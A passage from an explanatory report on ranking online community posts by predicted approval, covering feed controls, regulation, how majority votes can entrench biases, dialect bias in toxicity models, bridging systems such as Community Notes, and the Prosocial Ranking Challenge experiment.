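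MySky is closer to an ordinary feed, but it shows users its settings. Users decide what share of the feed comes from people they follow, posts those people liked, authors and topics the users themselves have liked, and popular posts. They can also set how much the ranking favors engaging or constructive posts. Raising one source's share lowers the others, so users can see what they are giving up. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders moved independently, which let users ask for conflicting things without noticing.

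### How many people use the controls

People say they want more control over their feeds, but there is much less evidence that many of them use it. Adweek reports that when Reddit removed the sorting options from its Home feed, it said more than 99% of its users used only "best" and "new" there. The figure doesn't show how many people ever switched between the two.

MySky has 60,000 daily users, which shows that a feed with visible controls can attract an audience. But that figure counts everyone who reads the feed, whether or not they change its settings. Participants in the other studies had agreed to try the controls, and many were paid, so they were probably more willing to use them than most users would be.

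People may leave the settings alone because they are content with the default, do not know the settings exist, or tried one and saw no difference. A platform that assumes they are all content will remove the settings. Even 1% of Reddit's daily visitors would now be more than a million people, some of whom may care a good deal about losing the option.

El Malki and colleagues describe a different risk, "user agency theatre", in which a company could add controls that few people use and then cite them as a reason to keep everything else the same. Most people will see whatever ranking is the default, so a community whose ranking is the default will have far more influence than one whose ranking is only an option in a menu.

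### Reddit's two feeds

In October 2026, Reddit gave its users a new but limited choice when it announced that it was dividing the home feed into "For You" and "Following". It had first tested the change on a small share of users. "For You" mixes posts from communities the user has joined with recommendations from elsewhere based on the user's interests and activity, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026). "Following" leaves out the recommendations. It also covers individual users the person follows, according to Reddit's own notes in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026).

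Oberoi (2026) reports in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* that the Reddit app opens on whichever feed the user last had open. This is sensible because a choice lasts until the user changes it. On platforms that always return to the recommended feed, people who want a different one have to keep choosing it.

The choice of feed affects where posts come from more than how Reddit ranks them. Someone who joined a gaming forum for strategy advice can use "Following" to avoid posts from forums they never joined, but this doesn't remove in-jokes posted in the gaming forum itself. In October, Reddit was also testing sorting options for the new feeds, which could give users some control over the order of posts.

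### Legal duties to offer a choice

Some governments regulate such choices. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria that their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with several options must make it easy to switch. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

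Ranking by a community's inferred values could probably serve as that option if every reader saw the same order, since the platform would not need to profile readers. The duty to explain is harder to satisfy in spirit. A platform could truthfully write that it ranks comments by "predicted community approval", but this would tell members almost nothing about which qualities the model had learned to score highly.

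Australia's government plans to go further by changing the default. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that users would see posts in chronological order unless they opted in to algorithmic ranking. If most people keep whatever feed they are given, this would affect far more of them than a right to switch does. Meta and other companies object that users claim to prefer chronological feeds but engagement always falls when they get them. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling may be good for people even though it is bad for companies that sell advertising.

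A better objection is that chronological order gives no weight to anyone's judgement, including the community's. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose when the platforms replaced their usual ranking with a chronological one. If comments on r/AskHistorians were chronological by default, a quick guess would be placed by when it was posted, however many members had downvoted it. A law aimed at companies' engagement algorithms could therefore also weaken communities' control through votes. It would do less harm if it allowed a ranking that the community had openly adopted to be the default.

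### Community defaults that members can replace

The platform, the community and the user can share control. The platform could set minimum rules for everyone, such as a ban on threats, because threats harm people however their feeds are ranked. The community could write its other rules and choose the default ranking, and each member could adjust or replace that ranking.

A single slider might be enough for most members. The software would combine two predictions for each comment:

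ranking value = (1 − s) × community's predicted approval + s × member's predicted approval

At s = 0, the member sees the community's order, and at s = 1, an entirely personal one. Suppose the gaming forum's model scores a joke 0.8 and a strategy tip 0.4, while a model of the tired regular's preferences scores the joke 0.1 and the tip 0.9. The joke ranks first until s reaches one third, and the tip ranks first after that. At s = 0.5, the joke scores 0.45 and the tip 0.65, so the regular sees the tip first, while the order other members see doesn't change.

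This arrangement has drawbacks. Members who see comments in different orders vote on different comments, so the platform would have to record each comment's position for each voter before comparing vote totals. Like Cura, it would also need enough votes from each member to predict what that member would approve of. And a personal slider can't restore a comment that moderators have removed, though a system like Cura could let members lower the threshold for their own feeds, for example from 50% of curators to 30%.

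A choice of community rankings might better serve the person who has no other forum to join. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that a group of users could curate a feed according to their shared values, publish it with a short statement of purpose, and let outsiders subscribe. Unlike a Facebook group, the feed could include posts by people outside the group. A few members of the recovery forum who wanted more practical advice could then publish their own ranking of its discussions, and others could use it without leaving the forum. A related idea in the paper, a daily ballot on the algorithm, would let members change a ranking without starting a new one.

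Alternative rankings of this kind require a platform that lets outsiders read and reorder its posts, as Bluesky does. Reddit is restricting access for independent software. It stopped accepting requests for public access to its data on 31 October 2026 and plans to end the remaining access in March 2027, to reduce scraping and automated abuse. Developers can move their apps to Reddit's own platform, where Reddit would decide what an alternative ranking could do.

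## How ranking by approval can entrench a community's biases

Whether ranking by predicted approval serves the community (Premise 5) depends a good deal on how the default ranking affects members whose tastes differ from most voters'.

"Bias" in such a ranking can mean at least three different problems. A majority can outvote a minority. If most members of a cycling forum race and the rest commute, posts about racing will fill the top of the page, though nobody has done anything wrong. Members can also reward prejudice, for example by upvoting insults aimed at foreigners. Finally, the model can make errors that mainly affect one group, by predicting low approval for comments that members would have liked. A more accurate model fixes only this third problem, because even a perfect prediction of prejudiced votes produces a prejudiced ranking.

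A ranking can reflect any of these biases without strengthening it. If 60% of the cyclists prefer racing posts today and 60% still do next year, the ranking has reflected their taste. Ranking by current approval entrenches a preference when it makes that preference stronger or harder to change.

### Sixty members against forty

Suppose a forum has 100 members and two kinds of post, A and B. Sixty members upvote every A post and downvote every B post, and the other 40 do the reverse. Each A post scores +20 and each B post −20, so A posts fill the top of the page although 40% of members want B.

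Now suppose that a tenth of the remaining members of the B group leave each month because they rarely see anything they like, and nobody else joins or leaves.

| Month | A group | B group | A group's share | Score of an A post | Members of the A group who would have to switch sides to put B on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | +20 | 11 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 | 62.5% | +24 | 13 |
| 2 | 60 | 32.4 | 64.9% | +27.6 | 14 |
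| 12 | 60 | 11.3 | 84.2% | +48.7 | 25 |

A model retrained each month learns the wider gap. A visitor would notice no change at the top of the page, because A posts filled it from the start. But reversing the ranking would have required 11 people to change their minds at the beginning, and would require 25 a year later.

The example assumes that everyone votes on everything, that nobody likes both kinds of post, and that B members leave because of the ranking. If they would have left a chronological forum just as quickly, the ranking didn't cause the departures. The result also depends heavily on nobody joining. With two new B members a month, the group would shrink only to 20, where arrivals and departures balance, and with four a month it would stay at 40. Departures might stop if B members regularly found a few posts they liked near the top.

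Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a more general version of this process:

group's size next round = present size × share who stay + new arrivals

In their version, the share of a group's members who stay falls as the model's errors for that group increase. A model trained to minimise its average error gives less weight to a group as the group shrinks, so its members leave faster. In one simulation, two groups started at the same size and the model was about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, retraining favoured the other, and after 500 rounds hardly any of the data came from the smaller group. One group can therefore come to dominate even if it didn't start as the majority.

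Hashimoto and colleagues also show that predicting a group's median position is less stable than predicting its average. If two equal camps hold opposite positions, the average prediction starts halfway between them and can stay there if people don't leave too readily. The median prediction jumps to the larger camp as soon as one is larger, however slow people are to leave. Ranking by score is similarly sensitive to a small majority, since 51 members against 49 would be enough to fill the top of the page with A posts.

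### When predictions change the votes

A ranking can also affect the votes of people who stay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predicted approval can work the same way, because a post ranked high gets early votes and later voters tend to follow them.

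Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, and their formula suits the forum with little change. Let θ be the amount by which the model's predicted approval for A posts exceeds 50%. Let μ be the true excess when the ranking has no influence, and let ε be the amount by which real approval rises for each unit of θ. Then

real approval of A posts = 0.5 + μ + εθ

If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3 (an invented value), a model trained on votes from before the ranking predicts 60% approval. Ranking by that prediction raises real approval to 63%. A model trained on the new votes predicts 63%, and ranking by that prediction raises approval to 63.9%. The process settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), or 64.3% approval.

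This end point is "performatively stable", which means that retraining on data the model helped create produces the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches such a point if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. The feedback therefore needn't keep growing. But at the stable point the model predicts 64.3% approval and 64.3% of voters approve, so the model would pass an accuracy test on current votes, and the test couldn't show that the ranking had produced 4.3 of those percentage points.

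Minimising the model's error while accounting for its own influence would make the problem worse. The best value of θ would then be μ/(1 − 2ε), so the model would predict 75% approval and push real approval up to 67.5%. That prediction would be too high, but the average error on individual votes would be lower because lopsided votes are easier to predict.

#### Why retraining might correct itself

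*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the best reason for optimism. Hardt divides an outcome into the model's influence and a "stable signal", the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. He proves that retraining can recover the order of items by stable signal even when the model's influence is much larger. If display position accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, repeated training still ends up ranking by quality.

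The method has to keep the predictions from growing, for example by rescaling them to a fixed overall size after each round. In the 90/10 case, the distance between the model's ranking and the stable signal (measured as the tangent of half the angle between them) then shrinks by at least a tenth each round. If the model underrated a good answer on r/askscience, that error wouldn't become a permanent bias against answers of that kind.

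However, the theorem requires every kind of content to remain in the data, and type B posts may disappear as the people who write them leave. The stable signal can also include a majority's taste or a persistent prejudice, which retraining would recover.

Even the order can go wrong if the ranking influences some posts more than others. In Hardt's simplest case, the long-run prediction for an item is its stable signal divided by one minus the ranking's influence on it. Suppose a joke has a stable signal of 0.30 and an influence of 0.5, while a repair guide has a stable signal of 0.36 and an influence of 0.2. The long-run prediction is then 0.60 for the joke and 0.45 for the guide, although the guide has the stronger stable signal. Such differences in influence are plausible, since the experiment with random upvotes on a news site found herding in politics but not in IT.

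### How rewards change what people write

Approval could also entrench biases if it affects how much authors post or what they post about. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, looked for such effects in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They matched authors whose post had scored in the top quarter for its subreddit that month with similar authors whose post had scored in the bottom half. They matched them on how often they posted, their earlier scores and removals, the age of their accounts and the words in the post. The researchers then compared how the two groups' posting changed from the 14 days before the post to the 14 days after.

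The researchers estimated that the highly upvoted authors' later posts scored 57% higher than they would have otherwise. These authors also posted 2.24% more per day, and moderators removed their posts at a 2.58% lower rate. The effects on scores and posting were still visible after two weeks. The increase in posting was larger for newcomers to Reddit. All the effects, including the one on scores (Cohen's d = 0.14, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small), were small compared with the ordinary variation between authors.

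These figures suggest a fairly weak push towards entrenchment. If everyone in the A group posted 2.24% more and the B group posted as before, the share of A posts would rise from 60% to 60.5%. The rewarded authors' later posts were also 0.34% less similar to the rewarded post than the researchers would have expected without the reward. That is evidence against the idea that upvotes lead people to write the same thing again. But an author can change the subject and keep the same opinion, as when someone who gets upvotes for mocking commuters might mock electric bikes next.

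Going viral is a much larger and rarer reward than reaching the top quarter of a subreddit, and it may have a different effect. In their study of highly upvoted posts, Goyal and colleagues cite research by Gurjar and others, which found that people whose posts suddenly went viral then posted more often and wrote posts more like the viral one.

Luck or the author's good judgement may also explain part of the 57%. An author who has just found a popular topic will do well with the first post and the next few, whether or not upvotes encourage the author. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out unmeasured changes of this kind.

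Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election changed what people saw without measurably changing several of their political attitudes over three months. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that even when a ranking doesn't change readers' beliefs, people who post can learn from it what spreads, which gradually changes what there is to read. The paper is a commentary on ranking by engagement and does not measure the size of this effect. The mechanism should also apply to ranking by approval, because it requires only that authors can see which posts do well and that some of them care.

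Counting only friendly reactions does not help much either. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* presents a theoretical model of how users' behaviour and a ranking affect each other. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

### Votes in hostile communities

Some of Reddit's worst episodes involved communities that approved of the content they saw. *#Gamergate and The Fappening* (Massanari, 2017) examines two of them, a harassment campaign against women in video games and the circulation of stolen nude photographs of celebrities. Drawing on a long ethnographic study of Reddit, Massanari argues that several of the site's features supported misogynistic activism. These included karma (the points users earn from votes), the mixing of popular posts from many subreddits, the ease of creating forums and accounts, and the policies on offensive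 content.

*Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises part of the argument, which is that the default order favours a mob promoting something over the smaller number of victims trying to have it removed. This is a harsher form of the 60/40 problem because many of the victims aren't members and can't vote. *Making a Radical Misogynist* (2022), a study of anti-feminist forums, found that karma and weak governance helped extreme ideas spread.

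*Upvoting Extremism* (Gaudette, 2020) compares the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that Reddit later banned, with 1,000 random comments from the same year. The most upvoted comments often attacked Muslims and the political left, and none dissented from the forum's dominant view. Gaudette concludes that voting helped create an echo chamber and made extreme views seem normal.

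The comparison shows what the forum rewarded, but it is weak evidence that voting made members more extreme. In the 60/40 forum, the top posts contain no dissent on the first day, before anyone has left or changed their mind. Moderation also affected the result. The forum's rules condoned anti-Muslim content, and *Upvoting Extremism* (2018), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the research, attributes the absence of dissent to rules against criticising Trump. To separate the effects of votes and rules, researchers would have to follow a forum over time, preferably one whose moderators allowed dissent.

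More broadly, Mann, Zulli and colleagues (2023) note in *Unsorted Significance* that research on algorithms and other structural routes to extremism hasn't found strong evidence of their influence. Votes can evidently reward hatred, and a model trained on r/The_Donald's votes would have learned to promote it. But it is much less certain how much hatred the ranking adds to what members already bring.

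### When the model misreads a dialect

Software that detects toxic language is the best-documented example of model error against a group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the early findings. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that widely used collections of labelled tweets linked features of African American English to toxicity. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five datasets.

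Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its probable dialect. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model's apparent errors can therefore come from prejudice in its training data.

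The problem persisted after the early classifiers. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) cites research from the same year that found significant bias against African American English. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) describes an attempt to reduce this bias by using GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the translation as harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless too. This reduced the bias more than earlier methods that targeted swear words and dialect markers.

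These studies tested toxicity, not approval, but the bias could enter a model of approval in two ways. Voters may mark down a dialect just as annotators did. The model may also use a toxicity score, as the feature-based classifiers in the VASTU benchmark do. If a forum's members like comments in the dialect, training on that forum might teach the model to ignore a misleading toxicity score. But if few members write in the dialect, the model will have few examples to learn from. Their comments would then start near the bottom, where hardly anyone would see them and cast the votes needed to correct the mistake.

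### Norms worth preserving

One reply is that communities exist to maintain stable, distinctive norms. People who enjoy quick guesses about the past are always outvoted on r/AskHistorians, and the forum is better for it. The VASTU data suggests that supportive language helps a comment more in advice forums than in gaming forums. A ranking that corrected every such difference as a bias would make all forums alike.

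A norm may even need protection. Goyal and colleagues cite research by Atcheson and others suggesting that online communities face a trade-off between growing and keeping their distinctive language. If thousands of newcomers join a specialised forum in a month, ranking posts by established members' past votes could help it remain the kind of place the newcomers wanted to join.

The reply is convincing when a norm concerns how people contribute and newcomers can learn it, as with citing sources. It is a poor defence of marking down someone's dialect, or of burying one side's posts in a forum that claims to welcome debate. Being distinctive to a community also isn't enough to justify a norm, because r/The_Donald had distinctive norms too, and much of the harm fell on people outside the forum.

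It also matters whether the norm would survive without the ranking. If r/AskHistorians showed answers in random order for a month, its members would presumably still prefer the ones with sources, which would mean the ranking follows a preference they hold independently of it. But if a forum's preference for A posts faded once B posts became easier to see, the ranking would have been maintaining that preference.

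### Remedies and what each can fix

**Exploration** means showing some posts regardless of their predicted approval. A platform could show every new post to 20 random members before ranking it. This would correct many model errors. For example, a comment in an unfamiliar dialect would get votes even if the model had underrated it. It would also keep every kind of post in the data, as long as people kept writing it. But it wouldn't help an outvoted minority. In the 60/40 forum, a B post shown to 20 random members would get about 8 upvotes and 12 downvotes and then rank low.

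Reserved slots address that problem directly. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule from voting theory called justified representation. If n users share k slots, then for any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, the selection must include a comment that at least one of them approves of.

With ten slots and 100 members, a group needs ten people to be guaranteed a post. The rule therefore guarantees the B group one post, although a proportional selection would give it four.

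| Posts in the ten slots | Approvals, if all 100 members see them | Members who see at least one post they like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 600 | 60 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 580 | 100 |
| 6 A, 4 B | 520 | 100 |

Losing 20 approvals out of 600 seems worthwhile to include 40 more people. Revel and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in real opinions about campus protests, using two sessions of about 300 people on Remesh, a service where participants vote on one another's answers. They selected eight comments on each of ten questions. Selecting by number of approvals left 18% of participants without any comment they agreed with. The rule cut this to 5%, and the selections based on approvals alone had on average only 1.05 times as many approvals. But each person had voted on only a small set of the comments, so a model filled in the rest, and nobody has yet used the resulting ranking on a live site.

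The rule doesn't require anyone to label users by race or politics, because it finds groups from their votes. Unlike bridging, it can also help a group whose favourite posts nobody else likes. It would give the same help to a tenth of members who enjoy racist jokes, so moderators would have to remove rule-breaking posts first. It would also have to start early, because if the B group kept losing a tenth of its members each month, by month 18 it would be too small to qualify for one of the ten slots.

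**Limits on retraining** can reduce the feedback between predictions and votes. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that deploying every update too quickly can change the data so much that the model has trouble converging. But if a model trained on VASTU's votes from 2016 and 2017 were never updated, it would hold today's members to the tastes of people who may have left years ago.

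A platform could instead estimate its own influence and subtract it. In the coin example, the first two retrainings raised the predicted approval of A posts by 3 points and then by 0.9. Hardt shows that the ratio of these changes, 0.3, is the strength of the feedback, and the platform can use it to recover the original 60%. The same calculation for individual posts would put the repair guide back above the joke. This method works only if tastes and membership stay the same between rounds, so departures like those of the B group would spoil the estimate.

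Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the model with extra weight on the examples it predicts worst, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In a test of an autocomplete tool with paid crowd workers, this method made minority users more satisfied. It may be less useful for votes, because its guarantee is strongest when errors differ more between groups than within them. On Reddit, two equally good comments from the same group can get very different scores, so the extra weight might go mostly to comments that were lucky or unlucky.

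The remedy should also match people's reasons for leaving. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that if people leave because a model makes errors about them, equalising the errors across groups keeps the groups' shares steady, while other common fairness rules can make the shares diverge. But equalising errors wouldn't keep the B group in the 60/40 forum. The model correctly predicts that most members will dislike B posts, and the B group leaves because the platform ranks by that prediction.

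**Audits by subgroup** can reveal problems that an average hides. If a model is right about 75% of comments by 90% of members but only 55% of comments by the other 10%, its overall accuracy is still 73%. Platforms could check newcomers separately, since their posts already have slightly lower odds of a high score. They could also survey people who have been harassed, because members of the same forum disagree considerably about how safe it is.

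Auditors who compare predictions with votes will find the model's errors but miss prejudice in the votes themselves. To detect that prejudice, they could write the same comment in two dialects, keeping the meaning as close as possible, and check whether the predicted approval changes. They could then show each version to a separate random group of members. If the model predicts more approval for one dialect and members also approve of that dialect more, the model is accurate and the members are prejudiced, and the platform has to decide whether to keep ranking by their approval.

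### Measuring entrenchment in a live community

Entrenchment is a plausible risk, but its size is unknown because none of these studies measured entrenchment caused by value-aligned ranking itself in a working community. Perdomo, Hashimoto and Hardt studied mathematical models and simulations, Lambert and colleagues studied ordinary upvotes, and the tests of VASTU and Cura used old votes.

A field experiment would have to assign whole communities at random, because members who see different rankings still read one another's posts and vote on the same ones. Some communities would rank by predicted approval and others by their existing method, long enough for members to leave and new ones to join. Researchers would record who stopped posting and ask members at the start and the end what they wanted to see. Before the final comparison, every community would show posts in random order for a few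 weeks. If votes were still more lopsided in the communities that had ranked by predicted approval, the ranking would have changed their members' preferences or driven some members away.

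## Counting approval across opposing groups

In the forum of 60 and 40, A posts fill the top of the page because the score adds all the votes together. A platform could instead count the same votes separately for each group. Bridging does this by ranking a post higher when people from groups that usually disagree approve of it.

Suppose someone writes a new kind of post, C, which 55% of each group upvote and everyone else downvotes.

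| Post | Approval among the 60 | Approval among the 40 | Score | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | +20 | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% | −20 | 0% |
| C | 55% | 55% | +10 | 55% |

A wins by score, but C wins by the lower of the two approval rates. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives the rule for any number of groups:

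bridging value = lowest approval rate in any group

Putting C first pleases 55 members instead of 60, but 22 of the 40 B members see something they like. The order also no longer depends on group size. If half of the B group left, an A post's score would rise from +20 to +40 and C's would fall to +8, but C's lowest approval rate would still be 55%. Bridging therefore removes one cause of entrenchment, the majority's growing lead. It does not help B posts, because no A member likes them.

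Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call this approach "diverse approval". They also count it as bridging when a platform ranks posts lower if reactions to them cluster at two extremes, or shows people posts from sources they don't normally see.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from partisanship

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. A model predicts each rating as follows:

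predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater factor × note factor

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater factor is a number for the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor is a number for the viewpoint the note appeals to. If the two have the same sign, their product raises the prediction. The model has no labels for who is liberal or conservative. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), it learns whichever viewpoints best explain the differences in how people vote.

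An example shows why the last term absorbs partisan approval. Suppose the mean and leniency together predict 0.4 for every rater, and rater factors are 1 on one side and −1 on the other. A note that averages 0.9 from each side has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a factor of 0. Another note averages 0.9 from the first side and 0 from the second. The model can match both averages only with a helpfulness of 0.05 and a factor of 0.45, since 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.

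These numbers stay the same even if 95 raters come from the first side and 5 from the second. But a plain average of the 100 ratings would be 0.855, which is 0.455 above the usual 0.4, so the partisan note would look almost as good as the note that both sides liked.

If all the raters come from one side, their ratings can't show whether the note is good or just partisan. X therefore penalises large values in the model, and penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as the factors. In the example, the explanation with the smallest penalty for an average of 0.9 from one side is then a helpfulness of about 0.08 and a factor of about 0.42. Laprevotte (2026) points out in *Needs More Ratings* that, oddly, one more "helpful" rating from someone on the note's own side can lower its helpfulness.

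X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets other conditions, such as having enough more "helpful" than "not helpful" ratings. This standard is demanding. If upvotes in the forum of 60 and 40 count as 1 and downvotes as 0, and a typical post averages 0.5, the helpfulness of post C is only 0.05. That ranks it above an A post, whose helpfulness is 0, but is far below the 0.40 required to publish a note.

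### Few notes, often late

X published about 11% of the notes that users wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). According to studies that Laprevotte cites, notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and a post has usually had about 80% of its engagement before its note appears. Published notes seem to be good. Medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

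The penalty on helpfulness causes some of the delay, because it has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

helpfulness = average surplus × ratings / (ratings + 9)

The surplus is how far a rating exceeds what the mean, the rater's leniency and the two factors predict. A note with 10 ratings needs an average surplus of 0.76 to reach 0.40, while a note with 50 needs 0.47. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only this condition in a reconstruction of X's main model. About a third would have passed with enough additional ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this third, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

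Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for each of five notes X published earlier. In a replay of X's data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Raters X had sampled at random found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published. When both systems published a note, the new rule typically published it 0.9 hours sooner.

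Publishing on less evidence also makes some manipulation easier. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published under the new rule, compared with 4.0% under the existing one. But notes are easier to suppress under the existing rule, where a single established account could block 24.4% of its targets, compared with 5.6% under the new rule.

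People already organise to suppress notes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate down a note that contradicted one of his or her posts on X. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours, and lost it about a day later. The journalists found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. They can't prove that the requests changed the result, because other raters may have disliked the note too. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists defences that X has added, including software that detects groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note collects more ratings.

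Meta uses a similar system in the United States. In March 2026 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, advised against introducing notes in countries with large disinformation networks or continuing conflicts. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board also doubts that a system with so few notes, published so late, can do much about harmful misinformation. In June, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company was still considering how to expand abroad.

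### Choosing a jury

Bridging requires approval from every group, but some groups may have more at stake in a decision than others. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) ask whose judgements a classifier should reproduce. Developers usually have several people label each comment and then train the classifier on the majority's answer. In the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, people disagreed 36% of the time about whether a comment was toxic, so the majority's answer overrode a lot of dissent.

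"Jury Learning" trains a model to predict how each of 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. Someone then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, or four seats for Black women when a comment concerns a Black woman. The software draws many random juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating and reports the median jury's decision. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

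On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one answer for everybody. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters, but only the affected communities could judge whether the new decisions were better.

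Juries and bridging can rank the same posts differently. Suppose a post pleases everyone in group A and 20% of group B. A jury with equal numbers from each group would give it 60% approval, ahead of post C with 55%. Bridging would put C first, because the other post's lowest approval rate in either group is only 20%. A jury also lets a community give extra weight to the people a comment targets, which bridging doesn't do. But whoever chooses the jurors can pick people who will give the desired answer, as can the administrator who picks Cura's curators.

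### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the largest experiment on rankings of this kind. They recruited 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. The extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers, but not on their phones. The experiment ran for six months from September 2024, through the presidential election. Each participant was in a control group or received one of five rankings:

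- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democratic politician.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with others that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, interesting and engaging.
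- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political views.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 0 to 100 scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40. The researchers compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States.

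Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This measure combined questions about upsetting content and content that was "bad for the world" with questions about useful information and meaningful connections, so a lower score can mean more bad experiences or fewer good ones. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

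The evidence for worse experiences is stronger than the evidence for less polarisation. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and with that many tests, a result as strong as the polarisation finding (p ≈ 0.02) could easily occur by chance. The result for experiences (p ≈ 0.002) would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. The 1.5-point change, taken by itself, narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level.

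#### Results for each ranking

In this table, an asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarisation in the first and worse experiences in the second. Engagement actions include likes, shares and comments.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day | Engagement actions a day, all three |
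|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.64* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.55* |

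Polarisation fell in all five groups, but the drop was significant in only two. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says on its website that the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart, so this doesn't prove that those two work better than the rest.

Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging by votes, and it did worst on both polarisation and engagement. But it used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than votes to estimate how an average Republican and an average Democrat would rate each post from 1 to 5. It then favoured posts for which the lower of the two ratings was high. The researchers didn't systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions. The ranking also started only in October and didn't apply to comment threads or individual subreddits. It is therefore a weak test of whether counting votes across groups would help a community.

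#### Whether engagement suffered

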